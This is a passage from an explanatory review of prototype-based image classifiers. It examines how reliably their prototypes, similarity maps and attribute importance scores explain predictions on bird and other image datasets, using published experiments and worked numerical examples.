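The second measure, consistency, uses photographs without added noise. A prototype is consistent if the same body part falls inside its box in at least 80 per cent of the test photographs of its species. Only 15.1 to 31.6 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed. One of the failures, a Yellow-billed Cuckoo prototype, landed on the wing in some photographs and on the belly or feet in others.

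Huang and colleagues altered neither the photographs nor the training data, so their results are stronger evidence about everyday use than either of Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. They are less direct evidence about visible similarity, because the score records body parts, not appearance. A prototype that responds to brown feathers might match a wing in one photograph and a back in the next. This would lower the score, even though a person who knew the prototype responded to brown feathers would see the similarity. The score also falls when a body part is hidden in many of the photographs.

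Ordinary data can also lead a model to rely on a likeness that is real but irrelevant to the species. Elhadri and colleagues list prototypes of backgrounds and shortcuts among the known problems of these models. For example, a green leaf helped a ProtoTree separate catbirds from terns. A test of visible similarity would not catch this failure, because anyone can see that two leaves look alike.

Researchers have also begun to estimate visible similarity on unaltered images without asking people. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) compares images with their prototypes using LPIPS and DISTS, which are designed to approximate human judgements of similarity. The paper's own model beat the best earlier one by 17 per cent on average across five datasets. The paper describes the measures as imperfect substitutes for human judgements, which would be too costly to collect on this scale. Both measures are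 computed from neural network features, so a good result may partly reflect agreement between two networks.

### Birds classified by car prototypes

Huang and colleagues' consistency scores raise the question of how networks can classify birds so well with prototypes like these. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) show that the prototypes do not even have to come from birds. They trained ProtoViT, a prototype network with a vision transformer as its backbone, on CUB but took the final prototypes from other photographs. One set showed birds of 13 species not in CUB, and the other showed cars. Each ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four small patches, and the maximum similarity score is 4. The table gives the accuracy on CUB's test photographs, averaged over five runs.

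| Backbone | Prototypes from CUB birds (%) | Prototypes from other bird species (%) | Prototypes from cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

The best network identified 200 species of birds with more than 85 per cent accuracy by comparing them with pieces of cars. This lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points, while the smallest network lost 6.7.

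A likely explanation is that the prototypes serve as landmarks. A person can work out where she is from her distances to enough known points, even if all of them are in another town. Similarly, about 2,000 similarity scores can describe where a bird's patches lie in latent space, and the last layer can learn which pattern of scores belongs to which species. The bird need not look like the prototypes. High accuracy therefore shows that the backbone separates the species and the last layer uses the scores well, but it is not evidence that the prototypes' pictures mean anything to a person.

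Some matches with cars do have a visible basis. A Least Auklet's eye matched a headlight with a score of 3.23, black wings matched black car doors, and the blue parts of a Lazuli Bunting matched blue bodywork. Baniecki and Biecek warn against treating these resemblances as the network's real reasons, because people who look for a likeness tend to find one. They argue that this also happens with bird prototypes, but is less noticeable.

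The prototypes from other bird species matter more in practice. A user would notice a car door among the reasons for identifying a bunting, at least if the picture were large enough, but would probably not notice a wing from a species that the model does not classify. With the two larger backbones, these prototypes also lower accuracy by less than two points.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". This conclusion is broader than their result, which concerns networks whose prototypes they deliberately replaced. The result does not show that a normally trained network's prototypes are as arbitrary as car parts. Baniecki and Biecek tested only birds and cars, though they expect the same result with other kinds of images. The same replacement is not possible in PIP-Net, because it has no projection step.

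The closest thing to a reply is an earlier argument by Huang and colleagues that accuracy and good prototypes go together. They reason that a network that compares a head with a stomach should make mistakes. Among the models they tested, the more accurate ones generally had higher consistency and stability scores. ProtoPNet was also more accurate on species with a larger share of consistent prototypes, and its consistency rose during training.

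These correlations come from networks with ordinary bird prototypes, where a better backbone could improve both accuracy and consistency. But the two measures do not always change together, even in Huang and colleagues' results. A ProtoTree was 71.2 per cent accurate with one backbone and 82.2 per cent accurate with another that had been pretrained on photographs of plants and animals, but its consistency was 16.4 per cent with both. When Carretero and colleagues removed two components from their prototype network, OPAL, accuracy hardly changed, from 85.6 to 85.0 per cent, while consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 per cent and stability from 75.9 to 65.1 per cent.

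## Which pixels and which prototypes a decision depends on

The standard way of drawing a prototype and its match in a new photograph does not account for how the backbone works. As a result, the two patches shown are often not the regions the network compared, though anyone comparing them assumes they are.

### Why enlarged similarity maps mislead

To draw a patch, ProtoPNet enlarges its similarity map by interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the 49 known ones. ProtoTree first sets every cell except the most similar one to zero, then does the same. Both procedures assume that a cell in the top left corner of the grid describes only the top left corner of the photograph.

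However, every convolutional layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before it, so the area of the photograph that can influence a cell, called its receptive field, grows from layer to layer. In a deep backbone, it can cover the whole photograph. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of the receptive field but never uses it.

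Enlarging the map also adds no detail. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on images in which 15 to 20 per cent of the horse photographs carry the photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, the enlarged map highlights the lower left corner, which contains both grass and the watermark. A user cannot tell from the map whether the network responded to the grass or the watermark.

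### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Gautam and colleagues propose an alternative, prototypical relevance propagation, which works backwards through the computation. It treats the similarity score as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the pixels in three stages.

The method first assigns all of the relevance to the cell with the highest score, since ProtoPNet discards the other 48 scores. It then divides the relevance among the 128 numbers in that cell's vector. Each number receives a share proportional to 1/(d + e), where d is the squared difference between it and the corresponding number in the prototype, and e is a very small constant. If a vector had only two numbers, with squared differences of 0.01 and 0.1, they would receive about 91 and 9 per cent of the relevance. Finally, the method moves the relevance back through the backbone, one layer at a time. It divides each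 unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed to that unit's value. Gautam and colleagues use a version that counts only positive contributions.

A drawback of the division among the 128 numbers is that a number close to zero in both the patch and the prototype counts as near-perfect agreement and receives a large share. The map may therefore highlight pixels because of a feature that neither picture has.

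Gautam and colleagues tested both kinds of map on a shortcut they had planted. They trained a ProtoPNet on five groups of traffic signs and put a yellow square, like a sticky note, on every stop sign in the training set. The network recognised all the test stop signs that had the square, but only 6.5 per cent of those without it. Judging by the enlarged maps, two of the ten stop-sign prototypes might include part of the square.

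Removing these two prototypes lowered accuracy on the marked signs from 100 to 21.6 per cent. When Gautam and colleagues then refitted the last layer with the remaining eight prototypes, accuracy on the marked signs rose to 88.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2 per cent. The other eight prototypes must therefore also have encoded the square, although their enlarged maps did not show it. This conclusion follows from the accuracy figures alone, so it holds whether or not relevance propagation is correct.

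(It is odd that removing the two prototypes raised accuracy on clean signs, from 6.5 to 38.2 per cent. Taking prototypes away from a class normally lowers its total. The increase is possible only if the last layer had linked at least one of them more strongly to another kind of sign than to stop signs.)

Another network was trained with the square on half of the stop signs. For one test image, its relevance maps highlighted the square for all ten prototypes, though more weakly for three. The enlarged maps highlighted broad areas around it. Yet this network recognised 94.6 per cent of the clean stop signs, so it did not depend on the square. A relevance map shows what contributed to a match in one image, and the same prototype may match something else when that feature is missing.

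Shapley values are another way to divide a score among pixels. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. A pixel's value is the average change in the score when that pixel is added to the image, taken over all possible orders of adding the pixels. The values add up to the difference between the score of the full image and that of an empty one. Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, applies this idea to prototype networks. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and far too many possible orders to try, so the values have to be approximated. They also depend on what replaces a missing pixel, such as black or grey.

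### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If a map highlights the pixels that a similarity score depends on, removing those pixels should lower the score. Xu-Darme and colleagues used this test to compare enlarged maps, relevance propagation and SmoothGrads, with a map of random values as a baseline. SmoothGrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and averages the result over ten noisy copies of the image.

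For each map, they blackened the most highly ranked pixels, up to 2 per cent of the image in steps of 0.1 per cent, and recorded what fraction of the original score remained at the same cell. Two per cent is about 1,000 pixels, nearly the area of one 32 by 32 patch. The table gives the average fraction for matches in test images. A lower fraction means that the map found pixels that mattered more to the score.

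| Model, backbone and subject | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | Relevance propagation | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, birds | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

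The enlarged map was the worst of the three methods in every row, and for the ProtoTree it was hardly better than the random map. It did better for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because those photographs were cropped to the bird, which left less background to highlight by mistake.

These figures are safest to compare within a row, because a ProtoPNet score drops much more steeply than a ProtoTree score as a patch moves away from a perfect match. This steep drop may also explain why deletion had a much larger effect on the source images of ProtoPNet's prototypes than on test images (0.39 on source images and 0.71 on test images, for the enlarged map with ResNet-50 on birds). A prototype matches its source perfectly, so even a small change removes most of the score.

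Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted up to 10 per cent of the pixels in each source image, chosen by relevance propagation. With a ResNet-50 backbone, ProtoPNet's score fell by 80 per cent on average before 2 per cent of the pixels were gone. With VGG-19, the same drop required deleting about 7 per cent, an area of three or four patches. The region a prototype depends on can therefore be much larger than one patch, and its size varies with the backbone.

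Xu-Darme and colleagues also used the bird outlines supplied with CUB to measure how often the displayed patch missed the bird. They counted a patch as background if less than 5 per cent of it overlapped the bird. With enlarged maps, 35.4 per cent of the ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9 per cent of its matches in test images appeared to be background. With relevance propagation, both figures were 0.5 per cent. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, again on cropped photographs, the share of matches on background fell only from 8.8 to 8.0 per cent.

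Part of the ProtoTree's improvement might come from how the patches were drawn. Xu-Darme and colleagues kept the top 2 per cent of pixels and cropped the image around them. If those pixels are scattered, the crop is large and more likely to include some of the bird. But SmoothGrads patches, drawn the same way, looked like background in 14.5 per cent of the matches, so cropping alone probably does not explain the 0.5 per cent.

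These results cast doubt on some earlier examples of shortcuts. An enlarged map that highlights the green leaf, for instance, is weak evidence that the ProtoTree relied on the leaf, because the network may have been responding to the bird beside it.

The user studies are also affected, because the outlines that Davoodi and colleagues used came from the similarity map and, like HIVE's rectangles, could be misplaced. The low ratings may therefore reflect both a difference in judgement and a faulty display, and neither study can separate the two. A better map would fix only the display. Xu-Darme and colleagues stress that a network can use the right part of a bird and still rely on something there that a person would not understand.

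### Changing the image outside the patch

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, by Sacha, Jura and colleagues, reverses the deletion test by changing everything except the displayed region. If the display correctly shows what the score depends on, the score should stay the same.

For each test photograph in CUB, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a rectangle around the top 10 per cent of values in its enlarged map. An algorithm then altered the pixels outside the rectangle in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower that prototype's score. Depending on how the images were scaled, a colour value could change by roughly 23 to 102 on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 8 in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments.

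Sacha and colleagues measured how far the score fell, how much the rectangle moved (the share of the old and new rectangles' combined area that only one of them covers), and how many prototypes of other species overtook the original one. The table lists each measure first for standard training and then for the proposed remedy. The figures are averages over three training runs with a ResNet-34 backbone.

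| Model | Fall in score (%) | With remedy | Movement of rectangle (%) | With remedy | Prototypes that overtook | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 1.7 | 24.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 1.7 | 27.7 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 8.4 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 0.1 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

With standard training, ProtoPNet lost almost a quarter of its score on average, although nothing inside the rectangle had changed. The changes also lowered its accuracy from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent. The ProtoTree's accuracy fell further, from 82.5 to 70.4 per cent.

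The fall in score exaggerates the differences between models, because the score changes steeply when the distance is near zero. A ProtoPNet score drops from 4 to 3.05 when the squared distance increases from only about 0.02 to 0.05. TesNet measures similarity differently, by projecting the patch's vector onto the prototype's, and Sacha and colleagues suspect that this is why it was so stable. But TesNet also did best on the number of prototypes that overtook the original, which does not depend on the scale of the scores.

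The algorithm searched for harmful changes, so the results show that pixels outside the rectangle can matter a lot, but not how much they matter in an ordinary photograph.

The remedy is to pass each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region blacked out, and to penalise differences between the two similarity maps. This lengthens training by about 40 per cent. Sacha and colleagues combined it with a simpler technique that covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise, so that the network learns not to depend on any particular region.

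Most of ProtoPNet's improvement came from the random rectangles. Used alone, they reduced the fall in score from 23.7 to 5.0 per cent and raised accuracy from 76.4 to 78.6 per cent. The penalty alone, at its strongest setting, reduced the fall to 2.9 per cent but lowered accuracy by about three points. The two together reduced the fall to 1.7 per cent and left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.5 per cent. The remedy hardly helped ProtoPool. Sacha and colleagues reported the best of several settings for each model, so the gains may be slightly overstated, but ProtoPNet's are too large to be explained by that selection.

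A more direct solution is to give the network only the pixels inside the patch. *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate segmentation model to divide a photograph into regions, crops a rectangle around each one, and passes the crops through the backbone one at a time, so a match cannot depend on pixels outside its crop. On CUB, ProtoMask was 73.0 per cent accurate with the segmentation model SAM2 but only 60.1 per cent accurate with another, SLIT. A ProtoPNet trained in the same study reached 68.6 per cent, and a PIP-Net 74.4 per cent. Both segmentation models also tend to divide birds of the same species in different ways, which makes it harder to learn prototypes that always stand for the same body part.

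Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) ran a similar test of relevance propagation in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, which compares ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net using 22 measures, 13 of them new. They used relevance propagation to mark each prototype's region on CUB photographs, added mild random noise outside it, and recorded how the similarity scores and maps changed. They describe the results as mixed. The regions were most complete for PIP-Net, followed by ProtoPNet and then ProtoPool. In ProtoPNet, the position of the best match often shifted, which suggests that its prototypes draw on wider areas than the relevance maps show. Relevance propagation therefore improves on enlarged maps, but its patches can also leave out pixels that matter.

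### Whether the displayed prototypes are enough

Even when the patches are drawn perfectly, a user normally sees only the few prototypes with the highest scores. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) ask whether these prototypes are enough to guarantee the prediction. They begin with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

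The network has five prototypes. The table gives their weights for each species and their highest scores in two photographs.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in photograph A | Score in photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
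| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For photograph A, the emperor's total is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal's is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. If it displays only its best match, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. Photograph B has the same best match with the same score, but the emperor's total is 137 and the royal's is still 115, so the network would display the same explanation while predicting an emperor penguin.

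Soria and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if every image that fits it receives the same prediction. Their abductive latent explanations consist of facts about an image's latent vectors, such as its similarity scores. To check an explanation, they work out the range of values that each score could still have. For each rival class, they then choose the values within those ranges that favour it most. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the explanation is sufficient.

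In photograph A, knowing that the royal's beak scores 8 and nothing scores higher is not sufficient, because both emperor prototypes could also score 8. Adding the next highest score, 3 for the emperor's neck patch, is sufficient, because no other prototype can then score above 3. In the worst case, both emperor prototypes and the shared back and belly score 3 and the royal's crest scores 0, but the royal still gets 95 and the emperor 81. So to be sure of the prediction, the user has to know that a feature of the other species, the emperor's neck patch, matched only weakly.

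Explanations for real networks are much longer. Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class, and added prototypes in order of their scores until the explanation was sufficient. The table gives the average number of prototypes required.

| Dataset | Prototypes in the network | Needed for correct predictions | Needed for wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
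| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | no wrong predictions sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CUB | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Chen and colleagues' woodpecker shows why an explanation needs so many prototypes. Its head and wing together contributed 10.9 points to its species' score. Suppose the other eight prototypes of its species contribute almost nothing, and every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the rest. To rule out a rival species, which also has ten prototypes, the user must know that the rival's prototypes score less than 1.09 on average. The explanation therefore has to list every prototype of any species that scores above about 1.09, which means a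 squared distance of roughly 0.5 or less. In a dataset with many similar birds, hundreds of prototypes could be that close.

The same reasoning explains why wrong predictions need longer explanations. They tend to have a smaller lead over the next class, so the user needs more information to rule out the alternatives. Soria and colleagues suggest that a long explanation could warn users that a prediction is uncertain.

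They also tried to shorten the explanations by using the distances between prototypes. If a patch lies at a distance of 0.1 from prototype A, and A lies 1.0 from prototype B, then the patch must be between 0.9 and 1.1 from B, so the explanation doesn't need to include that distance. Each of these explanations is a set of pairs of one patch and one prototype. On CUB, the explanations needed 671 pairs on average for correct predictions and all 98,000 for wrong ones. Soria and colleagues consider 671 an improvement because they count each of the 217 prototypes as 49 pairs, one for every patch, but a person would still have fewer facts to read with 217 prototypes than with 671 pairs.

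The averages do not quite support Soria and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading. On Stanford Cars, a sufficient explanation of a correct prediction contains 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may be enough for many photographs. The test is also very strict, because an explanation must hold for every combination of scores within the permitted ranges, including ones that no real photograph would produce. An explanation that had to hold only for real photographs could be shorter.

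A weaker standard is whether the network makes the same prediction when it uses only the displayed prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues selected images that met this standard with ten prototypes. In photograph A, the royal's beak is enough by itself, because with 80 points for the royal and none for the emperor, the network still predicts royal. This standard is reasonable for a user who wants to know what contributed most to a prediction, but not for one who wants to know what would have changed it, because that may depend on a prototype that matched weakly.

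Schlinge and colleagues' comparison also suggests that ProtoPNet's evidence is spread across many prototypes. They counted the prototypes with a similarity score above a tenth of the highest score in the image. On CUB, the average was 1,348 of 2,000 for ProtoPNet, 168 of 205 for ProtoPool and 68 of 858 for PIP-Net. Many of these belong to other species and have weights near zero, so the count overstates how many affect the prediction. But some weights are negative. ProtoPNet had about one negative weight for every four positive ones on CUB, and almost as many negative as positive ones on a dataset of animals with several labels per image. Users can't tell from a list of the closest matches which ones counted against the prediction.

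PIP-Net, which has no negative weights, was also the most accurate of the three on CUB, at 74.0 per cent against 70.2 for ProtoPNet and 67.3 for ProtoPool. All three were less accurate than in their original papers, partly because Schlinge and colleagues used a common setup instead of each model's best settings. Even PIP-Net's prototypes were hard to interpret from their relevance maps. A person could often guess what a prototype stood for from one picture, but the guess tended to fail when they saw the prototype's training image together with its match in a new photograph.

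## How attribute scores for prototypes are computed

A heatmap can show which region of a photograph a match depends on, but not which property of that region. To find the property, Nauta and colleagues alter one visual attribute of the photograph at a time and measure how far the prototype's similarity score falls. For example, if the score drops sharply when a blue bird is turned purple, the prototype probably depends on hue, and if the score stays the same, it probably does not.

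The method works on a trained network and changes nothing in it:

1. Set the strength of five alterations, one each for hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture, so that on average they change the network's latent vectors equally.
2. Make five altered copies of a photograph.
3. Pass the original photograph through the network and note the prototype's highest similarity score and the cell it came from.
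4. Pass the five copies through the network and note the prototype's similarity score at that same cell in each.
5. Subtract each of these five scores from the original score. The results are the local importance scores, which explain one match in one photograph.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every training photograph and average the local scores for each attribute, giving more weight to photographs that match the prototype well. The results are the global importance scores, which describe the prototype in general.

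Each photograph must pass through the backbone six times instead of once, so computing the global scores for CUB's 5,994 training photographs takes 35,964 passes. Each pass covers all the prototypes. A network with 2,000 prototypes has 10,000 global scores, and every new photograph adds 10,000 local ones. That is too many for anyone to read, and Nauta and colleagues recommend the local scores mainly for explaining unexpected results.

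The method was tested on a ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-121 backbone, trained on cropped CUB photographs. In principle, it can be used with any model that scores the similarity between a prototype and an image.

### Why these five attributes

Nauta and colleagues began with a list from data visualisation research that ranks the ways a designer can vary a simple mark on a page, including position, size, angle, spatial region, hue, brightness, saturation, curvature, motion and shape. They left out motion, which photographs lack, and counted curvature as part of shape. They also left out position, size, angle and region because they consider convolutional networks insensitive to these, at least when the network pools its values and is trained on suitably varied copies of the images.

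This argument is good for position, because ProtoPNet keeps only the highest of its 49 scores, wherever it occurs. It is weaker for size and angle, which a network has to learn from its training images to ignore, and may do so only in part. If a prototype of an eye in a close-up fails to match the smaller eye of a distant bird, none of the five scores will show why.

The method leaves out brightness because people recognise objects at very different levels of daylight and are more sensitive to contrast, the variation in brightness across an image. But this reason concerns human vision, and the network may still use brightness. Black and white feathers do not differ in hue or saturation, so the method cannot directly tell whether a prototype depends on a feather being white. The contrast score offers some indirect evidence, since lowering an image's contrast makes both white and black greyer.

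Texture is not on the list, probably because simple marks have none. Nauta and colleagues added it because neuroscientists have found that people use it to classify natural objects, and earlier research had found many texture detectors inside image networks. Users can add any other property to the method if a program can alter it in thousands of images.

### The five alterations

The program lowers the contrast by blending every pixel with the mean grey value of the photograph's greyscale version. It lowers the saturation by blending every pixel with its own grey value. The table shows how each alteration changes an orange pixel if the two values are mixed in equal parts. In this example, the photograph's mean grey value is 120 and the pixel's own grey value is about 164.

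| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixel | 240 | 150 | 40 |
| Lower contrast | 180 | 135 | 80 |
| Lower saturation | 202 | 157 | 102 |

Both alterations halve the gap between the strongest and weakest colour channels, from 200 to 100. The contrast alteration therefore fades colours as well as evening out light and dark, so a prototype that depends on strong colour could score high for both contrast and saturation. The saturation alteration isolates its attribute better, because it leaves differences in brightness almost unchanged.

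The program alters hue by converting each pixel to hue, saturation and value (a measure of brightness) and changing only the first. Hues form a circle, so half a turn changes orange to blue. White, grey and black pixels have no hue and stay the same. The alteration can also affect perceived brightness, since pure yellow looks much lighter than pure blue with the same value.

Nauta and colleagues made these colour changes with torchvision, an image-processing library for the PyTorch framework. In the torchvision documentation for *Adjust the contrast of an image*, a contrast factor of 0 gives solid grey and a factor of 1 gives the original image, so an equal mix of the two corresponds to 0.5. If a developer instead gives PyTorch's *ColorJitter* a single contrast setting of 0.5, it draws a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 for each image, and about half of the images gain contrast instead of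 losing it. The developer can set the exact range by giving a minimum and a maximum. The same rule applies to saturation, while for hue *ColorJitter* draws a shift from a range centred on zero.

Nauta and colleagues do not say which kind of setting they chose. The choice matters most for the local scores. If the strength is random, the hue of a photograph may barely shift, and its hue score will be close to zero however much the prototype depends on hue. Averaging over thousands of training photographs would remove most of this randomness from the global scores.

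To alter shape, the program shifts the photograph's pixels along sine waves, both horizontally and vertically. Straight edges become wavy and a beak bends, while the colours stay the same. The warp also moves parts of the image slightly. Because the method compares the same cell before and after the warp, part of the fall in the score could come from the beak moving within the patch, or partly out of it.

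To alter texture, it uses a technique for removing noise from photographs, described in *Non-Local Means Denoising* (Buades, Coll and Morel, 2011). The technique replaces each pixel's colour with an average of the colours of similar pixels, which can come from distant parts of the image. An ordinary blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, so it softens a bird's outline as well as its feathers. Non-local averaging mostly preserves the outline because the pixels on either side of it are not similar.

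Nauta and colleagues used the version in OpenCV, a computer vision library, with a strength of 4. According to OpenCV's guide, 10 is an acceptable value for removing noise, and higher values also remove detail. The purpose here is to remove detail, but 4 is a mild setting. It should smooth out fine, faint variations in the plumage, but bold patterns probably survive, since the pale spots on a dark wing resemble each other and are averaged together.

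The method treats the five attributes as independent. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes are not entirely independent, since removing noise can also slightly change shapes, and they leave measuring such overlaps to future research.

### Tuning the strength

The scores for different attributes are comparable only if the alterations are about equally strong. If the contrast alteration turned every photograph black, for example, contrast would look important for every prototype. A change of hue and a bend in a beak have no obvious common unit, so Nauta and colleagues used the network's own response. They adjusted the five alterations until each produced a mean distance of 0.0002 in latent space between the original and altered photographs. This is an L1 distance, which uses absolute differences between the numbers in the vectors, so it is not on the same scale as the squared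 distances in ProtoPNet's similarity formula.

Because of this tuning, the scores are a poor test of whether a network has a texture bias or a shape bias overall. If a network reacts much more strongly to texture than to hue, the developer has to weaken the texture alteration or strengthen the hue alteration to bring both to the same latent distance, which largely removes the difference from the scores. The scores are better suited to showing that one prototype depends on texture more than the network's vectors usually do.

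Alterations that are equally strong for the network may also look very unequal to a person, who might see an obvious change of colour in one copy of a photograph and hardly any change in the denoised copy. A high texture score next to a low hue score would then mean that a barely visible change affected the match more than an obvious one. To understand this, the user would need to see the altered photographs as well as the scores.

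The alterations are also matched in strength only on average. A shift in hue barely changes a photograph of a gull on grey rocks but greatly changes one of a bunting among leaves. A prototype for a grey bird could therefore have low hue scores either because its matches do not depend on hue or because the shift hardly changed the photographs.

### The local score

For one attribute, one prototype and one photograph,

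local score = g − g′

where g is the similarity score of the original photograph and g′ is the score of the altered one at the same cell. A positive score means that the alteration made the match worse. A score can also be negative, if the alteration happens to move the patch closer to the prototype. It can never exceed g, because a ProtoPNet similarity score does not fall below zero. A match that scored only 0.5 to begin with cannot have a local score of 2 for anything.

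Fixing the cell keeps the comparison on one part of the bird. Suppose a head prototype scores 4 on the head and, after the hue has shifted, 1.5 on the head and 2.5 on the belly. The hue score at the fixed cell is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. ProtoPNet classifies using the highest score in the photograph, which is now the belly's, so the score it uses falls by only 1.5. The local score therefore describes what a particular match depends on. It can overstate how much the alteration would affect the prediction but cannot understate it, because the highest score in the altered photograph is always at least as high as the score at the fixed cell.

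### The white pelican

In Nauta and colleagues' first example, the white pelican prototype with the white neck and orange beak matched a patch of a pelican in a test photograph. The table gives the local scores for this match, and its last column converts each score into the approximate factor by which the squared distance grew. The conversion holds when the patch is close but not almost identical to the prototype, because ProtoPNet's similarity score is then roughly the negative logarithm of the squared distance.

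| Attribute | Local score | Growth in squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 2.25 | 9.5 times |
| Shape | 1.01 | 2.7 times |
| Texture | 0.75 | 2.1 times |
| Saturation | 0.59 | 1.8 times |
| Contrast | 0.06 | 1.1 times |

Nauta and colleagues conclude that the network rates the patches as similar because of the beak's hue and shape. The hue score partly supports this. White feathers have almost no hue to shift, so the fall in similarity must come mainly from coloured parts of the photograph, and the beak is the most obvious of these. But the program shifts the hue of the whole photograph, including any blue water behind the pelican, and a cell in a deep backbone can receive information from all of it. Altering only the beak's pixels would show whether the beak is responsible.

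The contrast score helps show whether the network responds to the white of the neck. Lowering the contrast would have made the white greyer, and the match barely changed, so whiteness seems to matter little here, at least for changes up to this size.

The five scores add up to 4.66, but unlike the sum of a set of Shapley values, this total has no meaning. Each score comes from a separate experiment on the original photograph, so the scores are not shares of the similarity score and can add up to more than it. For example, if a prototype matches a beak only when it is both orange and a certain shape, altering either property could remove most of the similarity, and each would then get a score close to the full similarity score.

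### The spotted catbird

The second example is what Nauta and colleagues call a misleading prototype, one whose picture suggests a different feature from the one the network responds to. It comes from a photograph of a Spotted Catbird, a green bird with pale spots. In a test photograph of another species, the network matched the prototype to a patch of a different colour, with a high similarity score. A person seeing the prototype would probably look for something green and call the two patches different. According to the local scores, the match depended on texture, contrast and shape, and hue was unimportant. Nauta and colleagues attribute the match to the dotted pattern.

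The low hue score is weak evidence that hue matters little, because the patch already differed from the prototype in colour, so there was no colour match for a hue shift to destroy. The network's high score for the pair despite this difference is better evidence. Local scores explain why a particular patch matched, so they can miss a property that the prototype encodes but the patch lacks.

It is also unclear how much the texture score reflects the dots. At the strength Nauta and colleagues used, the denoising probably left most of the high-contrast dots in place and removed finer detail from the feathers around them. The contrast score fits their explanation better, because lowering the contrast makes pale dots fade into a darker background.

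The example still shows what the scores can add to a pair of pictures. The match looks wrong, and a user who sees only the pictures may conclude that the network has made a mistake. With the scores, she knows to compare the patterns on the two patches and can see whether they are alike.

### The global score

A user who wants to know what a prototype stands for, before she sees it matched to anything, needs a summary over many photographs. The plain average of the local scores would be misleading, because most training photographs do not contain the feature in question. If a prototype represents a certain beak, altering a photograph without that beak will hardly change its low similarity score. The local scores will be close to zero even if the shape of the beak is essential to the prototype. Nauta and colleagues therefore weight each photograph by its original similarity score:

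global score = (sum of g × local score) / (sum of g)

Both sums run over all the training photographs. Take an example with three of them:

| Photograph | Similarity g | Local score | g × local score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 9.1 | 3 | 15 |

The global score is 15 / 9.1 = 1.65, while the plain average is 3 / 3 = 1. Photograph C barely contains the prototype, so it has almost no effect on the global score. Without photograph C, the score would be 15 / 9 = 1.67.

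A real training set contains far more photographs like C. CUB has about 30 training photographs of the prototype's own species and about 5,960 of other species. Suppose the 30 each have a similarity of 4 and a local score of 1, and the others each have a similarity of 0.1 and a local score of 0. The weights of the 30 add up to 120 and those of the others to about 596, so the global score is 120 / 716, or 0.17. This is much higher than the plain average of 0.005, but only about a sixth of the local score in the photographs where the prototype is present. If the others had a similarity of 0.5, the global score would fall to 0.04.

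A global score of 0.17 could therefore reflect a strong dependence, and users should not compare global scores with local ones. Weak matches also affect comparisons between prototypes. If two prototypes depend equally on hue, the one with more weak matches in the dataset will have the lower global hue score. A developer could reduce this problem by ignoring photographs below a minimum similarity or by using the square of the similarity as the weight. With squared weights, the example with a similarity of 0.1 would give a global score of 0.89.

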